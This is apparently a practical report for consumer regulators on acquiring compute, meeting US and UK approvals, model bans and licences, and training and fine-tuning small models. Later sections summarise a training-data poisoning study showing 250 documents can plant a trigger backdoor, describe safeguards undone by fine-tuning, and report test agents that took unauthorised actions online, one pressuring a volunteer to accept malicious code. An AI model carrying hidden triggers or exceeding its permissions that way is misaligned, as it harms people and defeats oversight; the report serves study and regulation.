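The purchase should be the easiest step. Federal staff can put small purchases on a government card without seeking competing offers, and since October 2025 the usual limit has been $15,000. A $100 first trial is well under that limit. The full study costs $34,000 at Lambda's price, and purchasing rules forbid splitting it into three bills to stay under the limit, so the team needs a contract. This is often through a reseller that already has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government.

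The agency's chief information officer also influences the purchase. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026) describes a plan by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to give these officers "ultimate decision-making authority" over all technology purchases. A team would then be able to buy faster with the officer's support, but would be unable to buy without it. GAO, Congress's audit office, found outdated definitions and conflicting guidance on cloud purchases, so the buyer may also struggle to work out which rules apply.

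### FedRAMP and the choice of cloud company

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the assessment. Agencies are generally supposed to use certified services when a cloud will hold federal information, so the team can't choose a provider on price alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long had approval for their main cloud services, although the team should check that the approval covers the chips it wants. At the prices given earlier, 8,000 H100-hours would cost about $48,000 in prepaid blocks from AWS and $98,000 on demand from Azure. Having to use one of these large companies could therefore add $14,000 to $64,000 to the bill.

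Waiting for a cheaper provider to get certified used to be impractical. FedRAMP (2025) reports that at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, a new service that found an agency to sponsor it could expect certification to take two to three years, including more than a year for the final stage. Just over 350 services had been certified in 13 years.

The programme then moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, approved 131 services under the old process in one year and cut its final review to less than 30 days. FedTech (2026) reports an average authorisation time of roughly five weeks, but a similar figure that FedRAMP (2025) gave in July of that year covered only the review queue. Before joining that queue, a provider still has to build its defences, collect the evidence and, on the old route, find a sponsor.

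A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies on evidence that software can collect and check. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), this route opened to all providers in August 2026, and applications under the old system end in June 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that four classes, A to D, replace the old low, moderate and high levels. A study of public models with no confidential data could probably use Class B, the old low level. FedRAMP has also given AI services priority and aims to qualify some within two months. FedTech's example is conversational AI, so companies that rent out bare chips may benefit less.

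### The agency's authorisation to operate

The new rules call FedRAMP's approval a "certification", partly to stop people confusing it with an authorisation to operate (ATO). An ATO is a senior official's signed decision to accept the risk of running a particular system. It covers the people and procedures as well as the technology, so the same software needs a new ATO when an agency uses it for a different purpose (Carroll, 2026, *Outpaced*). A regulator's ATO for a chat assistant would therefore not cover fine-tuning attacks. Calling the project a test might not remove the need for a new ATO, because in Carroll's military example even a development environment with no classified data needs its own.

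The team first decides how sensitive its information is. It then selects security measures from a federal catalogue of more than 1,000, puts them in place and documents them. An assessor, who can be a paid contractor, checks the work before the official decides whether to accept the risk, which only a government official can do.

Nobody seems to know how long security approval takes on average. A Department of Agriculture official quoted by MeriTalk put the federal average at 210 days and his department's fastest approvals at about two months. Carroll searched public and internal government records for a baseline and found none. In a cybersecurity firm's survey that she cites, 20 projects took up to 36 months, and more than half lost time getting access to the right websites. Her study is mainly about the military, where approvals are probably harder. Precision Federal's *ATO acceleration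 playbook for AI systems* (2026) claims that AI systems take longer than others because assessors are unfamiliar with model weights. This explanation is plausible, but the playbook is also marketing material.

A 210-day wait would be about two months longer than the wait for a full NAIRR allocation, assuming the team's agency let it use the public machine without a separate ATO. Cost would be a bigger problem than the delay. According to an older Federal News Network report, an ATO can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That figure is for systems going into full use, and an ATO for a small experiment should cost less, but even $100,000 would be three times the price of the computing.

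Carroll blames much of the delay on incentives. The official who signs is accountable for data breaches but does not suffer if a project is late. An OMB official quoted by MeriTalk described the result as "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'". At the same event, a cybersecurity lead at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that agencies wrongly treat the catalogue as a checklist when they should choose the measures that fit the job. The team should use this argument to request a short list of measures. It has a good case because its models are public, it holds no personal data, and it can delete the rented machine after each run.

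OMB has been looking for ways to speed up these decisions. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was working on this, but in July DiMolfetta (2026) reported his planned departure in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*. Much earlier, 18F, a GSA technology team that has since closed, set up a small group to work on its own approvals and cut the time they took from between six and 18 months to 30 days.

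The software needs approval too. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the government-wide policy that required software producers to attest to their security practices. Edwards (2026), in *OMB Memo Calls for Risk-Based Approach to Software Security*, reports that each agency now sets its own policy and may still use the old attestation form. This could help agencies use open models, because a free download has no seller with an obvious reason to complete the form. It also means one agency may accept a model file that another refuses.

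### Chat assistants from OneGov and USAi

Managers may ask why the team can't use the AI tools the agency already has. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants for $1 per agency for a year through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. GSA also launched USAi that month, a platform where agency staff can try several companies' models.

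These deals let staff send prompts to a model but don't give them its weights, so the team couldn't use the deals for its fine-tuning attacks. Meta's Llama models, added to OneGov in September 2025, are a partial exception, but anyone could already download their weights, and the deal did not give agencies approved chips to run them on.

The assistants are still useful for drafting test questions and comparing answers, at almost no cost, but a long study should not depend on them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts, which Anthropic challenged in court. A team halfway through testing Claude would have needed another model. Grogan argues that a government avoids this dependence on a vendor if it holds the weights. However, its own rules can still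 stop it from using a model, as the bans on DeepSeek show.

### The UK route

A project of this size needs fewer central approvals in the UK. The Government Digital Service reviews large technology spending by departments and many other public bodies, and the long-standing thresholds were £100,000 for digital services and £1 million for other technology. The 8,000 hours would cost roughly £26,000 at Lambda's price, so the regulator's own finance staff would normally make the decision. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner should check which central controls apply to them.

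The team can then buy through G-Cloud, a framework contract that lists cloud services from many suppliers. A public body compares the listed services and can award a contract for the one that best meets its needs without running a full competition. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, replaced the rules inherited from the EU, but its main procedures apply to central government contracts only from about £135,000. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, called for a faster buying process for AI pilots, and the government agreed. That reform is more likely to help teams buying a finished product than a team of three officials renting chips.

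A British team could get stuck on security assurance. The National Cyber Security Centre has 14 principles for judging a cloud service, and suppliers on G-Cloud write their own descriptions of how they meet them. No central body issues a certificate like FedRAMP's. The government's Secure by Design policy requires departments and their arm's-length bodies to consider security from the start of a project and to name someone who owns the risk. That person's job is much like the American official's, but it involves less paperwork and there is less work from other agencies to rely on.

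The UK seems to have no official figure comparable to the 210 days. The wait probably depends on how busy the regulator's security staff are and whether they have dealt with a model file before. A regulator with a Gateway award on Isambard-AI avoids the purchase but must meet the conditions on novelty and publication described earlier.

### Workstations, partners and standing sandboxes

Teams in either country can reduce the number of approvals they need.

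| Workaround | What it avoids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone workstation | The cloud contract and FedRAMP | About $5,800 at 2024 prices, and much slower work |
| Research partner with its own machine | Buying and securing a computer | Little money, but some control over the work and its publication |
| Platform that already has approval | Most of the security measures | The platform's fee |
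| Standing sandbox | A new approval for each project | One full approval, plus staff to run it |

The workstation is the best choice for learning. Its A6000 chip has about a sixth of the H100's advertised 16-bit speed, so forty runs of one attack on a small model would take three or four days. All ten attacks on that model would take about five weeks, and the full study, including its allowance for mistakes, would take almost six years. The agency's security staff still have to approve the machine, but many of the usual measures concern networks and don't apply if it stays offline.

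Approved platforms suit teams that need more computing power. Carroll reports that software designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80% of its required security measures from it. Most of her examples are military, including the Air Force's Platform One, so a consumer regulator would have to check whether its own department or GSA has something similar.

A standing sandbox is a permanent, isolated environment where staff can load new models without repeating the approval process. In the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress created a task force to set up AI sandboxes at the Pentagon, according to Legis1. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes their purpose as experimentation and training, which beginners at a regulator also need. If approval costs $200,000 and ten projects use the sandbox, the cost per project is $20,000. Several small regulators could share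 a sandbox if the signed approval names all of them and covers fine-tuning and attacks from the start.

### Bans on Chinese models

Even with an approved computer, the team may not be free to choose its models. Grogan notes that in early 2026 most of the leading open reasoning models were Chinese, and several governments have banned or restricted DeepSeek. Many of their concerns are about its app and hosted service, which send users' data to China. Some of the bans also cover a copy of the weights on an isolated machine, even though it sends no data anywhere.

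The table compares four measures. Its sources are CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, AGORA's copies of two sections of the defence act (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*), and the *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) from NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency.

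| Measure | App and hosted service | Weights run in isolation | Research and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies (Homeland Security order, 2026) | Banned | Probably banned | By exception, with a "compelling justification" |
| Pentagon (section 1532) | Banned | Banned | Case-by-case waivers for research and for national security testing |
| US intelligence agencies (section 6604) | Banned | Unclear, because the ban is on a "covered application" | Unclear |
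| Czech critical and important public systems (warning, 2025) | Operators must treat as a high threat | Exempt if the model can't reach DeepSeek's servers | Exempt |

The Homeland Security order is the one that binds the consumer regulator. It bars agencies from buying any of DeepSeek's information technology and requires them to remove what they have. It would be risky to argue that a free download isn't a purchase, since CyberScoop understands the ban to cover the open-weight model. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* reports that the notice also warns of possible malware in the models themselves, which would be a concern with a local copy too.

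Press accounts disagree about the order's date and the deadline for requesting an exception. The order became public in October 2026, but CyberScoop dates it to 26 June, Cybernews to 26 July and TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* to late July. CyberScoop reports that agencies must request an exception 60 days in advance, while Cybernews says within 60 days. A team that needs an exception should read the notice and apply immediately. An investigation into DeepSeek's treatment of American consumers would have a fair chance of getting one, but a general study could use another model.

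The team could also load a banned model by accident. DeepSeek has released small models that it made by training Llama and Qwen models on its own model's answers. Their names include "Llama" or "Qwen", and they seem suited to a study of 20 small models. The defence act covers any AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any successor to it, so a Pentagon team would need a waiver for these models too. It is less clear how the bans apply to a version that an unrelated company has fine-tuned.

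Other Chinese models face fewer restrictions. Section 1532, the Pentagon's ban, requires the removal of AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and companies linked to High Flyer. For other Chinese developers, the defence secretary only has to consider issuing guidance. Freshfields describes the ban as covering AI from any company based in China, which is broader than the text. CyberScoop reports that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI model named in the Homeland Security order, so a civilian agency can still test Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi unless its own policy forbids it.

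After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The investigation shows why a ban without a testing exemption would be a mistake. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one of Moonshot's. A consumer regulator might well need to find out how such a model behaves. It could not rely on the White House's voluntary testing programme, which leaves out open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. CAISI would be the obvious partner because it has already tested Chinese models.

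Regulators that hire contractors may also face restrictions on which models those contractors can use. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, would have required contractors to use only AI systems developed and produced in the United States. Jenner & Block warned that this extended to foreign open-source components. Under a revised draft, contractors would only have to maximize their use of language models that US companies develop and run, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. PubKGroup adds that the clause applies when a language model processes government data. It is unclear whether GSA has adopted the clause, so a contract to test a Chinese model should state that the model is the subject of the work.

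The Czech warning is the most practical of the four for a regulator. It exempts security testing, research and analysis, and also open-source models that run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. Use of the second exemption could be disputed, because it requires the model's entire source code to be public, and DeepSeek, like most developers of open-weight models, has not published everything it used in training. A research team can avoid this dispute by relying on the first exemption.

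As of April 2025, NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek, most often restrictions on government employees' devices. A regulator in one of these places should ask whether the measure covers running the model offline without an account. It is unclear whether any UK-wide rule covers DeepSeek's weights, so a British team should get a written answer from its security staff.

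### Licences and unsafe files

Even if the government allows a model, its licence may forbid the experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek-R1 the MIT licence, and both let users modify and test the model almost freely. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits intentionally removing or getting round the model's safety measures, which is the purpose of a fine-tuning attack. The Llama licence also makes the user cover Meta's costs if someone else sues over the user's activities. US federal agencies generally can't accept this open-ended promise, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress hasn't provided.

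Licences can also restrict use by location. Llama 4's terms don't grant companies based in the EU, or individuals who live there, rights to its multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The European AI Office's power to demand access from a developer is separate from any public licence, but a national authority that wants to practise on these models should ask a lawyer first. The simplest solution is to choose models with permissive licences. This narrows the sample, though, and a regulator that wants to check Meta's claims can't substitute another company's model. It could ask Meta for written permission, but that would reveal the test.

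Model files can contain harmful code. Older ones often use Python's pickle format, which can run hidden commands as soon as someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format removes this risk because it holds only the numbers and a description of them. Some models also come with their own program code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it, so a careful team refuses that code or has someone read it first.

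The team should download the model from the developer's own account and compare the files with the published checksums, which show whether anyone has altered them. Compressed copies need particular care because volunteers make many of them. The team can avoid relying on those volunteers by converting the original to 4 bits itself, which takes a little GPU time. These steps don't reveal whether the developer trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, and the best protection against that is to limit what the model can do.

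### Isolation, harmful outputs and records

CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, points out that even a local model can leak data unless someone blocks its outside connections. The weights can't make these connections by themselves, but the software that runs them can. The danger grows when a harness gives the model tools. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW. One agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

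If the institute's specialists can have this problem, so can a team of beginners. The consumer regulator's study only needs questions and answers, so the model should have no tools or internet access. Staff can download and check the files on one machine, then move them to another that has no outside connection. On a rented machine, they can block all outgoing traffic once the files have arrived. The only real drawback is a minor inconvenience, as nobody can install a forgotten program partway through the afternoon.

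A successful attack also produces text that the team may not want to keep. For most dangerous subjects, staff can record whether and how fully the model complied without circulating the answer. They can encrypt the few examples they need as evidence and limit access to two or three people. Under US law, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be classified whatever its source, so a team without cleared staff should leave that subject to specialists. Sexual images of children are illegal to make in both countries, even for testing. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a scheme under which authorised organisations could test whether models can produce such images. A regulator without specific authority of this kind should leave such tests to organisations that have it.

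Staff should have their legal position in writing before they start. Attacking a copy of a model on one's own machine is not hacking, but an agent that escapes and breaks into someone else's computer could cause legal trouble. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was passed without a general defence for well-meant security research. US law usually protects federal employees from personal lawsuits over negligence at work, though not from criminal charges. A short memo from the agency's lawyers should name the project, the permitted subjects and the person who can stop a run. The agency also needs to tell its cloud company about the work, or the company may treat the hostile prompts as abuse and suspend the account.

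The team cannot delete everything afterwards, because prompts, results and settings may be official records. US agencies can destroy records only under an approved schedule, and British public bodies have similar duties. The text takes up little space compared with the weights. The study's 8,000 planned runs would produce about 1.3 terabytes of added weights with LoRA, or 128 terabytes if the team fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models and kept every copy. The team should agree with its records officer to keep the settings, the scores and a sample of the weights.

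Anyone may then ask to see the records. Freedom of information laws in both countries let regulators withhold some material whose release would undermine law enforcement, though UK regulators must also weigh the public interest. A general study unconnected to a case may not qualify. The team should store its most effective hostile examples separately from the method and results, and ask its lawyers before the first run which exemption would protect those examples.

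## Training and fine-tuning a model

With an approved computer, three officials can train a small chatbot from scratch in an afternoon. The free program *nanochat* (2025), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, takes a model through every main stage of training on a single machine with eight H100s. The chatbot will be poor, but the officials have to make choices that a developer's report covers in a sentence or leaves out. They can then fine-tune someone else's open model with LoRA, which is closer to what most businesses do.

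### Training from scratch with nanochat

Karpathy compares nanochat with GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model in 2019, which cost about $43,000 to train. Willison (2025) described nanochat in October 2025 as about 8,000 lines of code that could produce a conversational model in four hours for $100, or one slightly better than GPT-2 in 12 hours. By March 2026, nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2 in about two hours. Excluding the chat training, that costs $48 at Karpathy's assumed $3 per GPU-hour and about $65 at Lambda's October 2025 price.

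The team first chooses which text to train on. Nanochat downloads a public collection of web pages, and its table of record runs shows how much the choice of collection matters.

| Record (2026) | Main change | Hours of training | Loss (bits per byte) | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | 0.748 | 0.2585 |
| 2 February | Larger model, less precise arithmetic | 2.91 | 0.745 | 0.2578 |
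| 5 February | More text in each training step | 2.76 | 0.746 | 0.2602 |
| 4 March | Different dataset | 2.02 | 0.719 | 0.2571 |

The new dataset cut training time by 27%, while the two earlier changes together cut it by 9%. Both datasets are large collections of text from the web, so a developer could describe them in the same words. Someone who has swapped one for the other will want to know how much of the data came from each source, what the developer filtered out, and which alternatives it tried first.

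The program then builds a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. It chooses the tokens by finding strings of characters that often occur together in the training text. If most of that text is English, a word in Finnish or Polish usually breaks into more pieces than an English word. The team can see this by pasting in the same consumer complaint in two languages and counting the tokens. The version with more tokens takes more computation to process and uses more of the model's limited working space, which might matter to a regulator concerned with equal treatment.

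The tokenizer also has to stay with the weights. HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, published a model made with Karpathy's program and later reported that it produced only gibberish. After a dozen tweaks, the tokenizer files no longer matched the weights, and the original checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) was missing. A regulator that demands a model should therefore ask for the tokenizer, code and settings as well as the weights.

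During pre-training the team watches the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

loss = average of −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A model scores one bit on a token if it gave the correct token a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a probability of one quarter. Nanochat divides the total number of bits by the number of bytes of text, so that people can compare models with different tokenizers. A byte is roughly one English character. The January model scored 0.748 bits per byte, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between 1.7 equally likely characters.

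The loss falls steeply at first and then flattens, and the team must decide when further training is no longer worth the money. The loss is only a rough guide to ability. Between the two February records, it got slightly worse while the CORE score improved. The March loss is hard to compare with the others because the text used to measure it probably changed with the dataset.

### Scores, chat training and rewards

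CORE combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, which does not mean that it gets 26% of the answers right. Each test's accuracy is first adjusted for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On a four-choice test, where random guessing gets 25% of the questions right, a model that answers 40% correctly gets a chance-adjusted score of 0.20. An official who reads that score as plain accuracy would think the model did worse than guessing.

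The scoring method also changes during training. Wang (2026) studied nanochat's code and found that it tests the newly pre-trained model by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, never by having it write one. After chat training, nanochat either checks which answer letter is most likely or lets the model write freely and use tools. A rise in the score between the two stages could therefore come partly from the change in scoring method, which a developer's table may not mention.

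Chat training starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. Before this stage, the model may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. Afterwards it usually tries to answer. Nanochat also includes a script for generating conversations that teach the model an identity. Officials who have used it to give a model a false name and maker will be less inclined to treat a chatbot's account of its own origins as evidence.

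The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a school maths problem, a program checks the final number, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In Karpathy's results for the first version of nanochat, accuracy on these problems rose from 4.6% after instruction tuning to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning had slightly lowered the score on a test of difficult science questions, from 28.8% to 28.1%, where guessing would score 25%. Karpathy says talking to the model is like talking to a kindergartener.

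The team can read the answers that earned a reward. Some will have the right number but nonsensical working, because the grading program checks only the number. Developers often report that they used reinforcement learning, but a regulator also needs to know what they rewarded and whether anyone read a sample of the rewarded answers.

### What a compute threshold counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A nanochat run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹, so reaching the threshold would take about 250,000 runs. The team can calculate its own total with the earlier formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, but it is unclear what to put into it.

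One difficulty is that nanochat's design includes large lookup tables, which add parameters but almost no computation. Wang puts these tables at about 55% of all parameters, so an official who entered the full count would get more than twice the correct figure for most of the computation.

Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, an undercount of training compute. Writing a practice answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from the answer takes about six more. A developer that counted only the learning would leave out at least a quarter of the work, and more if it discarded many answers. The Act's recitals include fine-tuning and generating synthetic training text in the total. An official who has run ten short trials to choose a setting will also ask whether to count those.

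The threshold also corresponds to more ability over time. Nanochat's training time fell from 12 hours to two in about five months on the same type of machine. Part of this came from running operations faster, but better data and design also reduced the number of operations needed. If a regulator keeps the threshold fixed, developers can therefore train more capable models while staying under it.

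### Fine-tuning an open model with LoRA

Suppose the officials at the consumer regulator now want an 8-billion-parameter open model to answer questions about refunds in plain English, as a shop building a complaints assistant might. The officials collect example questions and answers, set some aside for testing, and fine-tune the model on the rest with LoRA.

A language model consists mostly of large tables of weights, called matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix W₀ unchanged and add the product of two thin ones:

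W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the team chooses, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The product B × A has the same shape as W₀ but can contain at most r independent patterns of change. With a rank of one, for example, every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row. A small rank works because adapting a model to a new task seems to need only a few such patterns.

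Training adjusts only A and B, so the number of trainable weights is:

r × (d + k)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. A square matrix of that size has 16.8 million weights, while its A and B matrices have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. The table applies the formula to all seven main matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

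| Rank | Added weights | Share of the original | File size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 million | 0.26% | 42 MB |
| 32 | 84 million | 1.0% | 168 MB |
| 128 | 336 million | 4.2% | 671 MB |

The saving can be even larger. Hu and colleagues trained only two matrices per layer, with a rank of 4, for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The added weights took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model.

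The LoRA matrix B starts as all zeros, so the added weights have no effect until training begins. The team can use this to check its software before training. With randomness turned off, the original model and the model with untrained LoRA weights should give the same answers, and if they don't, the software probably has a fault. A team that skips this check may mistake a change caused by its own harness for an effect of training.

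After training, the officials repeat the test on the refund questions they kept back, along with the refusal and general-ability tests described earlier. Each test has to be long enough to detect the change they care about. The standard error of a score is:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

With 100 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a rise to 75% could easily be luck. Looking at individual questions helps. If 12 went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, the team has little reason to believe the five-point improvement is real.

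The team should then vary the test while keeping the model the same. It can reword the instructions, reorder the answer choices, remove the formatting that marks who is speaking, or allow more randomness. Any of these changes can raise or lower the score, sometimes by more than the fine-tuning did. A developer's reported score therefore means little without the exact prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and the rule for marking answers.

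### When a modified model becomes a new one

The shop can distribute its LoRA weights as a separate file or merge them into the model. Hu and colleagues note that merging adds no delay when the model runs, and that subtracting B × A restores the original. A merged copy has the same size and design as the original, and may have a new name. A checksum would show that the files differ but not by how much, because altering even one weight changes the checksum completely.

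An investigator with both the original and fine-tuned weights can subtract one set from the other to see which matrices changed and by how much. If the difference in each matrix has a low rank, someone probably used LoRA, although rounding in the merged file can make the low rank harder to detect.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for that model is about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes at most 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, half a million times less than the threshold.

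This rule spares small businesses from duties they could hardly meet, since the shop knows nothing about how Meta trained the model. It is also easier to apply than a test of how much the model's behaviour changed. But officials who have watched a model's answers change after 20 minutes of training will see that the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much the training changed the model. They might reasonably ask the modifier for results from before and after the training, even when the law treats the model as the same one.

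### Poisoning the training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) details the poisoning study that the AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Developers collect much of their training text online, where almost anyone can publish, as the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes.

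Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. To test this, the team pre-trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team trained the two smaller sizes on three different amounts of text, and ran every combination three times with different random starting points.

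The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents. For the larger model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A developer's assurance that only a tiny share of its data comes from unchecked sources therefore doesn't rule out this attack, and a regulator should also ask how many documents that share contains.

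Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor. In a related experiment, the team poisoned a copy of Pythia, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and ran it on eight standard benchmarks. Every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. That is less than the 1.5-point difference between the clean model's published score on the logical reasoning benchmark and its score when the test was rerun, which was higher.

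It is unclear whose computers trained the 72 models. At 40% utilisation, the experiment would need about 175,000 H100-hours, or $700,000 at Lambda's price. Souly and colleagues used Baskerville, a public machine at the University of Birmingham, for the Pythia work. They also thank Isambard-AI's operators but don't link that machine to a particular experiment. Javier Rando, who lists Anthropic and ETH Zurich as affiliations, ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, so Anthropic may have supplied the computers. The study therefore doesn't prove that a public machine was enough for work of this size.

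A regulator could more easily imitate the experiments led by Alexandra Souly of the institute. For Pythia, the team resumed training from a saved checkpoint instead of starting again, and ran it for as few as 100 steps. The team could reproduce the original training conditions because EleutherAI had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimiser's records, whereas most open-weight releases include only the final weights. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and, through OpenAI's API, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

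The danger to finished products is less certain. Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, and the backdoors the team inserted in pre-training did not survive later chat training. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues did find backdoors that survived, but these were in larger models and had been inserted by fine-tuning. The 250 documents give regulators a reason to ask how a developer checks its data, but they do not prove that someone could secretly control a commercial chatbot with so few.

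### Removing hazardous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can protect an open model by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Seven of the ten authors list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, and the other three are from EleutherAI.

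A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The milder filter had a small language model review some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well as the ordinary model on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats.

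O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful subjects. Even fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

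A filter can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could fetch such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Teaching the models false facts about biology also failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

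The questions measured textbook knowledge related to weapons, so a high score would not show that a model could help someone make one. They were also easy to game. Choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version, and filtering did slightly better on the other. A regulator comparing two developers' safeguards could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the test's format.

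Filtering would probably help less with harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as harassment. Knowing how it works is still useful to a regulator, because several leading developers mention filtering their data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them explained precisely what they removed, how, how much, or how they checked the result, so a regulator can ask for those details.

Filtering takes more GPU time than the operation count of its small language model suggests. That model used less than 1% as many operations as training did, but the whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Pre-training one of the models should take about 16,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, which is more than a Gateway award on Isambard-AI provides. But O'Brien and colleagues have published the models, data and code, so a regulator can study the effects of filtering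 without training a model.

### What small runs cannot show

Karpathy's January run was uneventful, which is usual for a three-hour job on eight GPUs. When training is interrupted several times a day, as it was for Llama 3, engineers have to find failing chips, restart from checkpoints and decide whether a fault has damaged the model. An official who has only used one machine will have little idea how often interruptions happen or what a developer should record about them.

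Nanochat's training data is also public, while leading developers keep their data mixtures secret. Those mixtures may include licensed books, customers' conversations and text written by other models. Hands-on practice helps an official ask about such sources, but experiments on a small model cannot reveal what data a closed model was trained on.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is even harder to imitate. Nanochat uses school maths problems with a single correct number as the answer, while leading developers train agents on long tasks with many tools, where the model has far more ways to earn a reward without doing what the developer wanted. The team could see a simple version of this problem in its own run, but it would not learn how often the problem occurs in a capable agent or whether the developer's checks would catch it.

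Results from small models can mislead too. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) warns that settings tuned on a small model do not carry over to a larger one, though he finds that many other ideas do. Common rules of thumb also vary with a model's design. Wang puts nanochat's best ratio at about 10.5 training tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used 20.

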